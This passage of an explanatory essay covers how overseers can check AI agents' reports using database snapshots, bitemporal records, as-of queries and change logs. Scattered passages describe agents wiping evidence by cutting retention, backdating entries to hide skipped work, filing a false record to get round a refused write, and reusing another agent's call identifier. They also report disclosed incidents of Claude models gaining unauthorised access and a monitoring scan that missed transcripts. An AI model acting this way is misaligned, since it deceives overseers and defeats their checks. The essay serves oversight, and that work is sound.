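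The results were weaker in a second environment, AppWorld, where the researchers tested only the part that decides whether to check. Harmful actions got through in 7.9% of cases, compared with 19.0% for an agent that never checked. But the agent that could check completed only 28.0% of its tasks, compared with 35.5% for the other.

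## Snapshots: reading a system as it stood at one moment

The price of item 118 is a single value, but many claims involve several values at once, such as "I moved 30 from account B to account A, and the total is unchanged". To check a claim like that, the overseer needs a snapshot, which is a view of a system in which every value belongs to the same moment. Reading the values one after another doesn't reliably produce one. Suppose each account holds 50:

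1. At 14:00:00 the overseer reads account A and gets 50.
2. At 14:00:01 the agent moves 30 from B to A, so A now holds 80 and B holds 20.
3. At 14:00:02 the overseer reads account B and gets 20.

She adds 50 and 20, gets 70, and concludes that 30 has gone missing. Both readings were correct when she made them, but the accounts never held 50 and 20 at the same time. If she had read B first and A second, she would have found 130. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, call this read skew.

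With two accounts, version numbers are enough to catch the mistake. The overseer reads A and its version number, then B, then A's version number again. If the number is the same, A didn't change in between, so both values were true when she read B. This doesn't work well for a thousand busy records, because some of them will nearly always have changed before she finishes.

### Keeping old versions of each row

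Many databases can produce a snapshot because they don't overwrite a row when somebody changes it. They add a new version, marked with the time of the transaction that wrote it, and keep the old one for a while. After the transfer, the database holds four row versions:

| Account | Balance | Written at |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 09:00:00 |
| A | 80 | 14:00:01 |
| B | 50 | 09:00:00 |
| B | 20 | 14:00:01 |

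To answer a query as of 14:00:00, the database takes the newest version of each row written by then, which gives 50 and 50. As of 14:00:02, it gives 80 and 20. Each pair adds up to 100. Old versions never change, so the read doesn't have to block writes (Google Cloud, *Spanner* documentation).

The database uses only versions from transactions that have committed, meaning their changes are final. Both halves of the transfer have the same time because they belong to one transaction. If the agent's software had sent them as two transactions, a snapshot could fall between them, and the missing 30 would be a real fault in the agent's work.

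A snapshot may also cover fewer statements than the overseer assumes. PostgreSQL is a widely used database. According to its *Introduction* to the subject, each statement reads the data as it was some time ago, whatever the current state. Under the default settings, the next statement can read from a newer snapshot. The overseer should therefore request both balances in one statement, or ask for a single snapshot for her whole transaction.

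### Two doctors leave at once

Berenson and colleagues also defined snapshot isolation, a set of rules for transactions that write as well as read. A transaction reads the data that others had committed by the time it started, plus its own changes. When it tries to commit, the database checks whether another transaction has written to the same data and committed since it started. If one has, the commit fails, a rule they call "first-committer-wins". This rule would have prevented the agent from overwriting the colleague's promotional price of 38, if the agent's transaction had stayed open from its read to its write.

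Acting on a consistent view can still be unsafe. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) gives the example of a hospital that must always have at least one doctor on call. Alice and Bob are both on call. One transaction confirms that at least two doctors are on call, then takes Alice off the list. Another does the same for Bob at the same time. Each reads a snapshot from before the other's change, and they write to different rows, so the first-committer-wins rule detects no conflict and both commit, leaving nobody on call.

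This is write skew. If two agents had made these changes, each could truthfully report that it had confirmed two doctors were on call before removing one. An overseer who checked the reports separately would find nothing wrong with either. She has to check a snapshot taken after both changes against the rule that at least one doctor is on call.

The transactions can prevent write skew by locking the rows they read, or by both updating a dummy row that exists only to make them conflict. PostgreSQL's serializable mode prevents it automatically. It runs transactions on snapshots, tracks which ones read data that others are changing, and cancels one when write skew or a similar error is possible. In Ports and Grittner's tests, this reduced performance by less than 7% compared with snapshot isolation. However, a database's "serializable" setting may provide only snapshot isolation, as PostgreSQL's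 did before version 9.1 and Oracle's still did in 2012.

Even an overseer who only reads can be misled. In another of Ports and Grittner's examples, a shop tags each receipt with the current batch number. A program reads that number, 7, and prepares to save a receipt. Somebody then closes the batch, which raises the number to 8. The overseer runs a report on batch 7, which should now be final, and gets a total. The program then saves its receipt with the number 7, and the total changes. The overseer's snapshot was accurate, but the total was not yet final. Serializable mode prevents this too, if all three transactions use it.

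### Several machines without a shared clock

To transfer 30 from account B to account A on another machine, B's machine deducts 30 and sends A's machine a message to add 30. Until the message arrives, neither account holds the money, so a snapshot has to include messages in transit as well as balances.

If the machines had a perfect clock in common, they could all record their states at an agreed time. Chandy and Lamport assume that they have no common clock, and that nobody may stop the system while the recording takes place. They compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds with several cameras, none of which can capture the whole scene. Their method uses a marker, a special message that has no effect on the system's ordinary work:

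1. One machine starts by recording its own state. It then sends a marker through each of its outgoing connections, before any further messages.
2. When another machine receives its first marker, it records its own state and records the connection that delivered the marker as empty. It then sends markers through its own outgoing connections, again before any further messages.
3. When a machine that has already recorded its state receives a marker through another connection, it records what was in transit there. This is every message that arrived through that connection after the machine recorded its state and before the marker.
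4. Once every machine has received a marker through every incoming connection, the recording is complete, and the machines can send in their parts.

The method requires connections that deliver every message in the order sent, and a route from the starting machine to every other machine.

For example, machine 1 holds account A and machine 2 holds account B, each with a balance of 50. Machine 1 records A as 50 and sends a marker. It then moves 10 from A to B, which lowers A to 40 and sends the 10 behind the marker. Before either arrives, machine 2 moves 30 from B to A, so B falls to 20. When the marker arrives, machine 2 records B as 20, records the connection from machine 1 as empty, and sends a marker back. Machine 1 receives the 30 before this marker, so it records the 30 as in transit. The recorded total is 50 + 20 + 30 = 100, which is correct.

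The recorded state never occurred, because A had already fallen to 40 when B fell to 20. But it could have occurred if machine 2 had sent its transfer first. Neither machine had received the other's transfer when it sent its own, so they could have sent them in the opposite order and ended with the same balances. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could always have gone from its actual state at the start of the recording to the recorded state, and from there to its actual state at the end. No order of events could have produced the overseer's earlier reading of 50 and 20 with nothing in transit.

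This makes the method reliable for stable properties, which stay true once they become true. If a stable property holds in the recorded state, it also holds when the recording ends. If it doesn't hold in the recorded state, it didn't hold when the recording began, though it may have become true since.

An overseer could use this to check an agent's report that all its subagents have finished. If she asks each subagent in turn, the first may be idle when she asks but then receive a new task from the second. If the second is idle by the time she asks it, both will appear to have finished even though work remains. With markers, the task would show up as a message in transit. For a condition that isn't stable, such as a price of 40, the recorded state shows only that the system could have passed through a state where the condition held. All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading*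 (2015) lists several uses of these techniques, including detecting finished or deadlocked computations and saving consistent checkpoints for recovery after a failure.

### Clocks that are never quite right

Spanner, Google's worldwide database, gives every transaction a time instead of using markers. This works only if the times put the transactions in the right order. In Google Cloud's example, a customer has $50 in checking and $50 in savings. An application deposits $200 in savings and, after the deposit finishes, withdraws $150 from checking. If the server handling the withdrawal has a slow clock, the withdrawal may get an earlier time than the deposit. A snapshot for a moment between those times would show a total of −$50 across both accounts. An overseer might then blame an agent for a negative total that never existed.

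Corbett, Dean and colleagues (2013), in *Spanner*, describe how the database avoids this. Its clock service, TrueTime, returns an interval guaranteed to contain the true time. GPS receivers and atomic clocks keep the interval narrow. Each machine synchronises every 30 seconds, and in between the service allows for its clock drifting by 200 microseconds per second. The possible error therefore grows from about 1 to 7 milliseconds before the next synchronisation.

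When a transaction is ready to commit, Spanner gives it a timestamp no earlier than the end of the current TrueTime interval. It then waits until that time has definitely passed before letting anyone see the result, so any transaction that starts afterwards gets a later timestamp. The wait is at least twice the possible clock error, or about 8 milliseconds when the error is 4 milliseconds. As a result, an audit of the whole database as of a given time includes exactly the transactions that had committed by then. Google now also offers a software-only version of TrueTime, which calculates its intervals from network delays and clock drift, according to Google Cloud's *TrueTime and external consistency*.

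An outside email service usually doesn't pass on markers or use the database's clock, so the overseer has to go back to reading one system after the other. If an agent lowers the price of item 118 to 40 and then emails customers about it, she might read the price just before the change and the list of sent messages just after the email, and the agent would appear to have announced a price that it never set.

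She can avoid this by checking the messages first and the price second, the reverse of the order in which the agent acted. If the email is on the list, the agent should already have changed the price, although a colleague may have changed it again since. If the email service records when it sent each message, she can compare that time with the price history. But if the two systems' clocks may differ by two seconds, she can't tell which of two events one second apart came first.

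### Asking what the price was at 14:04

A database that keeps old versions for long enough can answer as-of queries, which ask for the state at a stated past time. This is what the overseer of item 118 needed at 17:00. If she asks for the price as of 14:04, the four histories in the first table give 40, 50, 45 and 50. A result of 40 shows that the price was right just after the agent reported. A result of 45 points to the typing mistake. A result of 50 means that the agent either wrote nothing or changed the wrong item. The answer is the same whether she asks at 17:00 or the next morning, so drift no longer weakens the check. (The times are transaction times, which show when the database held a value, not when the value was true in the world.)

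As-of queries can be very precise. Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel* explains that users of its cloud database can query a table as it stood at a given time or immediately before a particular statement ran. If the overseer has the identifier of the agent's write, she can compare the table just before and just after it, which leaves almost no time for a colleague's changes to get mixed in.

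Snapshots are limited mainly by how long a system keeps old versions. Snowflake keeps them for one day by default and for up to 90 days on its more advanced editions. For BigQuery, Google's database for analysing large amounts of data, the default is seven days and the minimum is two, according to Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe*. BigQuery then holds deleted data for another seven days, but customers can't query it directly and have to ask Google's support staff for access. In both systems, a query about a time outside the retention period returns an error. An overseer who expects a dispute should save a separate copy before the period ends.

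She should also control who can change these settings. A Snowflake administrator can set the retention period to zero, which ends as-of queries for that data. Shortening the period also eventually removes access to existing older versions. An agent with administrator rights could therefore destroy the evidence of its own work, perhaps only because somebody asked it to cut storage costs.

Some changes don't appear in an as-of query. Snowflake uses a table's current columns even when it returns old data, so the result doesn't show the table's structure before an agent altered it. BigQuery's feature doesn't restore a table's metadata, and it excludes several types of table, including most tables whose data is stored outside BigQuery.

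Files and disks need snapshots for the same reason accounts do. If a backup program copies folder A and then folder B, and someone moves a file from B to A in between, the copy won't contain the file. In *Global States*, Blanton (2021) points out that file-system snapshots, database checkpoints and laptop hibernation all need to record a state as if in a single instant, which is usually possible on one machine but hard across several. A disk snapshot still leaves out anything a program has in memory but hasn't saved.

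### Comparing the state before and after a run

The overseer can look for changes that nobody asked for by comparing two snapshots, one taken just before the agent starts and one just after it finishes. She lists every row added, removed or changed between them. For item 118, the list should contain one entry, a price that went from 50 to 40. If the agent changed item 181 instead, that item will be on the list. Where as-of queries are available, she can request both snapshots afterwards.

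In a busy shop, the list will also include other people's changes. If there are 500 items and colleagues change each one about once every 100 hours, they will make an average of 2.5 changes during a half-hour run. Even the expected entry for item 118 could come from a colleague's change.

One solution is to run the agent on a private copy of the database. Snowflake can copy a whole database as it stood at a past time, and developers who train agents use similar copies to start every attempt from the same state. Nobody else works on the copy, so any change to it must come from the agent or from programs that run there automatically. But the copy may not behave exactly like the original. For example, Snowflake leaves out scheduled tasks when it copies part of a database as of a past time. A good result on a copy also doesn't show that the agent's later work on the real system succeeded.

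A mistake that the agent reverses during the run won't be on the list of differences between the snapshots taken before and after the run, even if it did harm. Suppose the agent sets the price of item 181 to 40 by mistake and restores the old price ten minutes later. A customer may have bought the item in the meantime. Extra snapshots during the run make it more likely that one will catch the wrong price, but a shorter mistake could still fall between them. The overseer might still find the sale if the snapshots include the table of orders.

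A database snapshot also leaves out effects outside the database. Restoring the snapshot from before the run would bring back the old price, but it wouldn't recall an email or refund a card. A trial run on a private copy will still send real messages if the agent's tools are connected to the real email service.

### Rebuilding the web pages an agent saw

An overseer usually can't query somebody else's website as it stood at an earlier moment. If an agent reports that it found the cheapest apartment for a student in Detroit, an overseer who follows its links will often see the page without the filters and sorting that the agent used. The agent's software can save screenshots, but the overseer can't use them to see what a different filter would have shown. A full log contains everything the agent did, most of which doesn't matter for checking the answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*,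 examined 96 runs by web agents and found that the agents took about 12 steps per task, of which only three were needed to trace or check the answer.

The HANSEL system selects those steps and rebuilds the pages. A language model, GPT-5.4, reads the agent's log and picks out the pages the agent's answer relied on. The software then opens each page on the live website and repeats the agent's clicks, searches and filters until the page is in the same condition. It highlights the relevant parts in red, and the user can work with the page directly. In the Detroit example, the agent had set the right filters but searched in Highland Park, a different city. The user can see the mistake and correct the location without repeating the rest of the search.

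HANSEL selected 86.3% of the pages that human reviewers considered necessary, and the reviewers had also chosen 80.2% of the pages it selected. About one in six of its highlighted passages was invalid, sometimes because the model presented its own reasoning as text from the page.

Zhang and colleagues then tested HANSEL with 14 people. Each person checked eight answers from web agents, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that showed the answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces included the agent's step-by-step log. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer.

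| Result | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the participant was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| Right in the end, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Right in the end, when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |

HANSEL made checking faster and easier and made people much more confident, and all three differences were statistically significant. Participants also gave four more correct answers out of 56 with HANSEL, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, participants using HANSEL still failed to give the right answer about a third of the time. Some of them checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct.

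The study was small. Participants knew researchers were watching, so they may have checked more carefully than they would at home. They also operated the interface by remote control, which made some pages hard to read. The answers came from agents built on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are much weaker than current models, and newer agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot than a search in the wrong city.

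HANSEL repeats the agent's steps on the website as it is now, so its pages aren't snapshots. This works well for checking how the agent searched, since a wrong location or a missing filter will still be visible next week, but it is much less reliable for checking what the agent found. One task in the study was to find the latest Reddit posts that mention a certain television character. If somebody posts a new one after the agent finishes, the rebuilt page will make a correct answer look wrong. Similarly, if the cheapest apartment has been rented out, it may no longer be on the list. To check what was on the page at the time, the overseer has to use the page contents that the agent's software logged during the run.

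## Records that keep two times for every fact

An as-of query returns what a database held at a past moment, but the database may have been wrong. Suppose the overseer asks for the price of item 118 as of 14:30 and gets 40. At 16:00 a colleague checks the till receipts and finds that customers paid 42 from 14:03 to 15:10. The question "what was the price at 14:30?" now has two correct answers, 40 on the price list and 42 at the tills. To give both, a database has to store two times with every fact.

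### Valid time and transaction time

*The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines the valid time of a fact as the time when the fact is true in the part of the world the database describes, and its transaction time as the time when the fact is current in the database. If a price list describes what the tills charge, the valid time of a price is the period in which customers paid it, and the transaction time is the period in which the list contained it. A table that records both times is called bitemporal.

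Whoever enters a fact usually supplies its valid time, which may be in the future, as when the manager enters a price for next Monday. The database assigns the transaction time, which can't be in the future, and nobody may change it afterwards. The two times have many names. PGCon's *Temporal Databases* (2019) lists "actual time" and "record time" among them, and the SQL standard for database queries uses "application time" and "system time".

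In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) credits the database researcher Richard Snodgrass with showing that the two times are independent. Someone can record a fact before it becomes true, or correct the record after the fact has stopped being true.

A single timestamp can't show whether an entry records a change in the world or corrects an earlier entry. Suppose the price list stores only the time of each write: 50 at 09:00, 40 at 14:03, 45 at 15:10 and 42 at 16:00. The 15:10 entry records a price change in the shop and the 16:00 entry corrects an older entry, so the tills still charge 45. Anyone who reads the latest entry will conclude that the price is now 42.

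The colleague could instead replace the agent's 40 with 42 and keep the time 14:03. The list would then give the right price for every moment of the day, but it would appear to have contained 42 all along, and the agent's "done at 14:03" would look false.

### The price of item 118 in six rows

A bitemporal price list avoids both problems. In the table below, [14:03, 15:10) means from 14:03 up to but not including 15:10, so a price that ends at 15:10 and one that starts at 15:10 leave no gap and don't overlap. The sign ∞ means the database has no end time yet.

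| Row | Price | Valid time | Transaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | [09:00, ∞) | [09:00, 14:03) |
| 2 | 50 | [09:00, 14:03) | [14:03, ∞) |
| 3 | 40 | [14:03, ∞) | [14:03, 15:10) |
| 4 | 40 | [14:03, 15:10) | [15:10, 16:00) |
| 5 | 45 | [15:10, ∞) | [15:10, ∞) |
| 6 | 42 | [14:03, 15:10) | [16:00, ∞) |

The rows came about in four steps:

1. At 09:00 somebody records a price of 50, which opens row 1.
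2. At 14:03 the agent records 40. The database closes row 1 by giving its transaction time an end. It opens row 2, in which the 50 stops at 14:03, and row 3, in which the 40 starts then.
3. At 15:10 the colleague records 45. The database closes row 3 and opens row 4, in which the 40 stops at 15:10, and row 5 for the 45.
4. At 16:00 the colleague enters the correction. The database closes row 4 and opens row 6, which has the same valid time and a price of 42. Row 5 stays open, because the correction doesn't affect the present price.

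Closing a row changes only the end of its transaction time, so the list still contains everything it ever held. Anyone querying the list now has to give two times, the moment they want to know about and the moment whose record they want to use. The database returns the row whose valid time contains the first and whose transaction time contains the second.

| Query | Matching row | Answer |
|---|---|---|
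| The price at 14:30, as recorded at 15:00 | 3 | 40 |
| The price at 14:30, as recorded at 17:00 | 6 | 42 |
| The price at 17:00, as recorded at 17:00 | 5 | 45 |

The agent's report matched the record at the time, since row 3 gave a price of 40 from 14:03 onwards. If the agent meant that it had written 40 to the price list, its claim is true. If it meant that customers would pay 40, the claim was false from the start, but nobody could have learned this from the list before 16:00. The overseer should find out how prices get from the list to the tills, because the fault may lie there. She also needs a column showing who wrote each row, since the two times don't show this.

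The same rows help her judge decisions that relied on the record. Suppose an agent handles a return at 15:30. The customer bought item 118 at 14:30, so the agent looks up the price at that time and refunds 40. The customer had paid 42, so the shop still owes 2. But the price at 14:30, as recorded at 15:30, was 40 (row 4), so the agent used the best figure the shop had. An overseer who consulted only the corrected record would blame the agent for the error. The rows don't prove that the agent looked up the price, so she also needs a record of its queries.

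### What databases offer

Efforts to add both times to SQL began in the 1990s and stalled in 2001, when the international standards body cancelled the project. The SQL:2011 standard finally included them. A database that follows it can maintain the transaction times itself and close old rows automatically. For valid time, a user can limit an update to a period, and the database splits the rows to fit. The first query in the table above would look like this:

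```sql
SELECT price FROM prices
FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-12-04 15:00:00'
WHERE item = 118
  AND valid_from <= TIMESTAMP '2026-12-04 14:30:00'
  AND valid_to   >  TIMESTAMP '2026-12-04 14:30:00'
```

Support varies between products. IBM's Db2 has supported both times since version 10, and MariaDB added transaction time in version 10.3 and valid time in 10.4. Microsoft's SQL Server added transaction time in 2016 but not valid time, so its users have to create their own valid-time columns and split the rows themselves.

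PostgreSQL 18 added constraints that can stop two rows for the same item from having overlapping valid times. PostgreSQL's *Temporal constraints* describes a similar rule for references between tables. With it, a discount could refer to a price only for a period when that price exists.

The next step was a command for changing a fact during part of its valid time. *Waiting for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) explains that it would have shortened the existing row's period to the part being changed and inserted new rows for the rest. The developers accepted the command in April 2026 but withdrew it in September, so version 19, released on 19 November, doesn't have it. Users have to split rows by hand, and the constraint rejects overlaps but not gaps. PostgreSQL also leaves transaction time to add-ons, and PGCon lists several that maintain it with triggers, small programs that run at every write.

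A ban on overlapping valid times doesn't work for the whole six-row table, because rows 3 and 5 correctly cover 16:30 in different states of the record. SQL:2011 handles this by enforcing such rules only on current rows. In PostgreSQL, a user can get the same effect by moving closed rows to a separate history table.

### The time of the decision

Some designers add a third time, the decision time, which records when somebody made the decision behind a fact. Suppose the manager decides at 13:30 on Friday to lower a price from Monday, and the agent enters the new price at 14:03. The valid time starts on Monday, the transaction time starts on Friday at 14:03, and the decision time is Friday at 13:30. If the new price is missing from the list as recorded at 13:45, the overseer can tell that the entry was late rather than the decision.

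Decision time could also clear up the earlier case in which an agent's price of 40 overwrote a promotional price that a colleague had entered at 14:02, a minute earlier. From the transaction times alone, the agent appears to have overruled the promotion. But if the agent's software recorded that the model chose 40 at 14:01, the overseer can look up the list as recorded at that moment and see that the price was 50. The agent's decision was already out of date when it acted, so the appropriate fix is a conditional write.

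SQL:2011 has no built-in third time, so decision time goes into an ordinary date column. Jensen and colleagues call this user-defined time. The database stores it like any other value and gives it no special treatment in queries, so its reliability depends on whoever enters it.

### Memories of what an agent believed

In 2026 several researchers built bitemporal memories for agents. Unlike the shop's price list, such a memory holds what the agent has read or heard, and its transaction time is when the agent learned each item. If nobody tells the agent about the colleague's price of 45, its memory will still contain 40 at 17:00.

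This makes the memory poor evidence about the price but good evidence about the agent's honesty. Suppose the agent told a customer at 16:30 that item 118 cost 40. The price list shows that this was false. If the agent couldn't rewrite its memory afterwards, the memory shows that it had reason to believe what it said.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing four timestamps with each memory, marking the start and end of the period when the fact was true and of the period when the agent believed it. An overseer can then reconstruct what an agent believed on Tuesday about Friday, and distinguish a claim that was once true from one that never was. According to the guide, giving recent memories more weight is enough for most short-lived agents. Engram, the system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026), also links each fact to the one it replaced and to the conversation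 it came from.

According to *Time and Space* (2026), existing systems of this type mainly store conversations, and researchers test them with questions about what somebody said. The scores therefore measure how well the systems recall conversations, which is a different task from settling a dispute about a database.

*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) describes a store that adds a new version at each update and keeps the old ones. The test used 60 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark on long chat histories, and measured how often the answer was among the ten memories retrieved. On ten questions about facts that had changed, a search of current versions and a search by date each succeeded eight times. The latest values still held on the date of the question, so neither search needed the history.

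On ten questions that involved working with dates, the search by date did worse than the search of current versions. It returned nothing for two of them, which Niksarli and Baheti consider correct because the relevant conversation took place after the date in question. On the other eight, it found three answers and the search of current versions found five. They attribute this to the software collecting the 100 closest matches, many of them outdated versions, before filtering by date, which can push the right answer out of the top ten. Eight questions are too few to measure the size of this effect.

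The searches by date used only valid time, so the experiment didn't test whether the store could reconstruct what it had held earlier. The published design might fail at this because, as Niksarli and Baheti describe it, an update ends the old version's transaction time but not its valid time, and doesn't add a row like row 4 in the price table. A request for the price at 14:30, as recorded at 15:30, would then find no match. The store also keeps only users' messages, so an overseer couldn't use it to look up what the agent had claimed.

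*post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) shows the benefit of valid time more clearly. It describes a system that extracts facts from documents and records both times for each one. When the answering model received each fact's valid time along with the fact, its score on LongMemEval's questions about dates rose from 49.6% to 88.1%. Both scores come from the same stored facts, so differences in extraction can't explain the gap.

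But most texts don't state when a fact began or ended, and Rajah's system treats a fact without dates as always valid. If a later document contradicts it, the order of the documents determines which fact replaces the other. A note that reads "item 118 costs 40" would therefore also count as true for the morning, unless another document limited it.

### A memory that treats the two times as equal

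*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design for a coding agent's memory. A language model extracts facts from each session, and fixed rules decide which value is current. A value becomes valid at the time of the message that states it, so valid time and transaction time start together. If a user writes on Friday that the team moved to a new database last Tuesday, LEDGER dates the move to Friday.

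The correction to item 118 would cause a worse error. If the model extracted 42 as a new value at 16:00, the rules would mark 45 as valid only until then and make 42 the current price. Reading the latest entry in a list with one timestamp per entry leads to the same mistake.

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their main test couldn't reveal this weakness, because every change in their artificial conversations was mentioned at the moment it happened. Under those conditions, on conversations they hadn't used during development, GPT-4.1 mini answered 88.2% of questions correctly with LEDGER, compared with 83.3% when it received the entire history. Current models are far more capable and may need less help with a long history.

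Keeping old values helped a lot with questions about earlier dates. On the development conversations, LEDGER answered 69 of 93 such questions correctly, while Mem0, a memory product that overwrites a fact when it changes, answered 27. The model with the entire history answered 74. Of LEDGER's 24 failures, 16 concerned a time before the first value its model had extracted.

LEDGER also ranks its sources. The agent's own statements can never set or change a value, which is sensible if an overseer wants to check those statements. But a tool's output ranks equally with the user's statements. If a tool returned "price set to 40" but the write never reached the shop's database, the memory could record the price of 40 as a fact.

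### The rules in force at the time

An overseer may also need to know what an agent was allowed to do when it acted. Suppose the shop allowed discounts of up to 20% on Monday, when the agent lowered the price from 50 to 40, then reduced the limit to 10% on Tuesday. If the overseer checks Monday's change against the current rule, she will wrongly conclude that the agent broke it.

*Quipu* (Brown, 2026) describes a database for facts that agents write, which keeps both times for its rules as well as its data. The database checks each write against its rules before accepting it, then stores a signed record of the outcome. Because old rules stay in the database, an overseer can repeat a check with the data and rules from the time of the original check.

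In a scripted test, Brown changed one rule partway through and then repeated 56 earlier checks. The 50 approvals among them all came out the same under the original rule and would all have failed under the new one. Brown wrote both the database and the script, so the result shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would matter in practice.

The other six checks had ended in refusals, which Quipu can't fully repeat because it stores the outcome of a refused write but discards the contents. The overseer can confirm which rules applied, but she would need the agent's own transcript to find out what it had tried to write.

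This works only if the rules are in the database. Brown also examined five decisions by a real program that guards against risky code edits. The program had enforced a limit that was in its own local settings but not in Quipu, so anyone replaying those decisions from the database alone would not have found the rule behind them.

### What can go wrong with either time

The person or program that enters a fact also supplies its valid time, so the valid time can be wrong. An agent that skipped the price change at 14:03 could enter it at 16:55 with a valid time starting at 14:03. A query at 17:00 for the price at 14:30 would then return 40, as if the agent had made the change on time. The transaction time would still be 16:55, so an overseer who wants to check when an agent acted should rely on the transaction time. A late entry doesn't prove deception, since the colleague's honest correction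 also had a valid time that began two hours before it was entered.

A table with only valid time would keep no such trace of the late entry. *Language-Integrated Query for Temporal Data (Extended version)* (2022) notes that users of such a table can edit the times directly and overwrite or delete rows.

 

Neither time shows whether the fact is true. In another of Brown's tests, language models had to file records about households, including one in a district where they had no authority to write. After Quipu refused that record, one model filed the household under a different district. No rule stated where the household belonged, so Quipu accepted the false record and would have preserved it with accurate transaction times.

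Like a "last modified" column, transaction time is only as trustworthy as the database that assigns it. By definition, nobody may change it, but an actual system has to enforce that rule. Detecting a backdated transaction time requires a tamper-evident log.

Even a sound database may be ambiguous about the last second or two. Jensen and colleagues require transaction times to agree with the order of the transactions, but not to equal the moment each change became final. If a write began just before 15:00 and finished just after, whether it appears in the record as of 15:00 can depend on the database product.

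Deletion rules may remove the history on purpose. When a user asks LEDGER to delete a fact, it erases the current value and all past ones, and keeps only a marker showing that a value existed. In the tests by Islam and colleagues, no deleted value reached the answering model afterwards. This protects the user's privacy, but an overseer who later asks what the agent believed last month will learn only that somebody requested a deletion. LEDGER doesn't delete copies in older backups and logs, so those may survive.

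If a supplier's website keeps no history that the overseer can query, she can build her own record by having a program save the price every hour, but it will have exact times only for her readings, not for the price changes. If the program finds 40 at 14:00 and 45 at 15:00, the price changed between those times, and the record should contain both as limits instead of a valid time that starts at 15:00. The record then can't confirm or refute an agent's claim that the supplier charged 40 at 14:30.

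## Logs and receipts: reconstructing what the agent did

Many systems store only their present state, so at 18:00 the overseer can't look up what they held at 14:00. If a system also logs every change, she can work out the earlier state by starting from the present one and undoing the changes made since 14:00.

### Working backwards from a count

Suppose the agent reports at 14:00 that the shop has 120 units of item 118 in stock. At 18:00 the overseer counts 97. According to the log, the shop has received 30 units and sold 53 since 14:00. She subtracts the deliveries and adds back the sales:

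97 − 30 + 53 = 120

The agent's report matches this calculation, but it would be wrong if thieves had also taken five units that afternoon and nobody had logged the loss. The shop would then have had 125 units at 14:00, because 125 + 30 − 53 − 5 = 97. The overseer would have confirmed a false report, and she would have rejected a correct report of 125. Her error equals the net total of the unlogged changes since 14:00, and she can't detect it from the calculation alone.

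An earlier count can reveal the problem. Suppose the staff counted 140 units at 09:00, and the log shows 15 sales between then and 14:00. Working forwards from the morning count gives 125 units at 14:00, while working backwards from the evening count gives 120. The difference of five is the net unlogged loss over the whole day. If only losses went unlogged, the true figure lies between 120 and 125, depending on when the losses happened. Matching results wouldn't prove that the log is complete, since an unlogged delivery can cancel out an unlogged loss.

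Auditors do this calculation when a company counts its stock after the date of its accounts, for example on 5 January for accounts that end on 31 December. International Standard on Auditing 501 requires them to get evidence about whether the company properly recorded the changes in stock between those dates. They usually test such records in two directions. They pick entries from the log and look for the invoice or delivery note behind each one, which can expose invented entries. They also pick invoices and delivery notes and check that the log includes them, which can expose missing entries.

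Changes close to the cut-off need particular care because they may be logged after it. If the shop sold three units at 13:58 but logged the sale at 14:01, an overseer who goes by the log time will add those units back and overstate the stock at the cut-off by three.

An earlier price is harder to work out from a log than an earlier stock count, because "set the price to 45" doesn't show what the price was before. Either the log has to store the old value too, or the overseer has to start from an earlier known price and work forwards.

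Old values can also show whether the agent's write reached the database, which the agent's transcript can't. If the write took effect, the colleague's log entry at 15:10 will show a change from 40 to 45. If it didn't, the entry will show a change from 50 to 45, as long as no other entry is missing in either case.

### Entries that are missing

Version numbers can expose a gap in a log. An overseer who finds entries for versions 7 and 9 but not 8 knows that one is missing. This doesn't help with the stolen units, because nothing was written to the database when they left the shop.

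What a log includes also depends on which program keeps it. If the shop's website logs only the changes people make through it, the log will miss a price that an administrator changes directly in the database. The database's own log normally includes both, because the database needs it to recover after a crash.

Even when a log is complete, an overseer who searches only part of it can miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of sessions in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from sessions that also had internet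 access. The company noticed the missed transcripts in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The original count of three had depended on an unstated claim that no relevant transcripts lay outside the first search.

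### Who made each change

A correct final state doesn't show that the agent produced it, since a colleague may have set the right price. If the shop gave the same job to two agents and both report success, you can't tell from the price which one set it.

The most direct evidence is a log that records the author of each version. This works only if each agent has its own account. If the agent and a nightly pricing program both log in as "shop-api", the log will show that one of them wrote the value 40, but not which. Sessions of the same agent also need separate credentials if the overseer wants to tell them apart.

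An operation identifier gives a more exact match. The agent's software attaches a unique identifier to each call, and the database stores it with any resulting write. The overseer can then look for the same identifier in the transcript and the database log.

| Calls in the transcript | Writes in the database log | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | The call took effect once |
| One | None | The request failed or is still waiting, or the log is incomplete |
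| One | Two | Other software resent the request |
| None | One | The transcript is incomplete, or someone else used the agent's credentials |

The surrounding software should create and attach the identifier. Models sometimes copy values wrongly, as Zheng and colleagues found with version numbers, and a dishonest agent could reuse the identifier from another agent's successful call.

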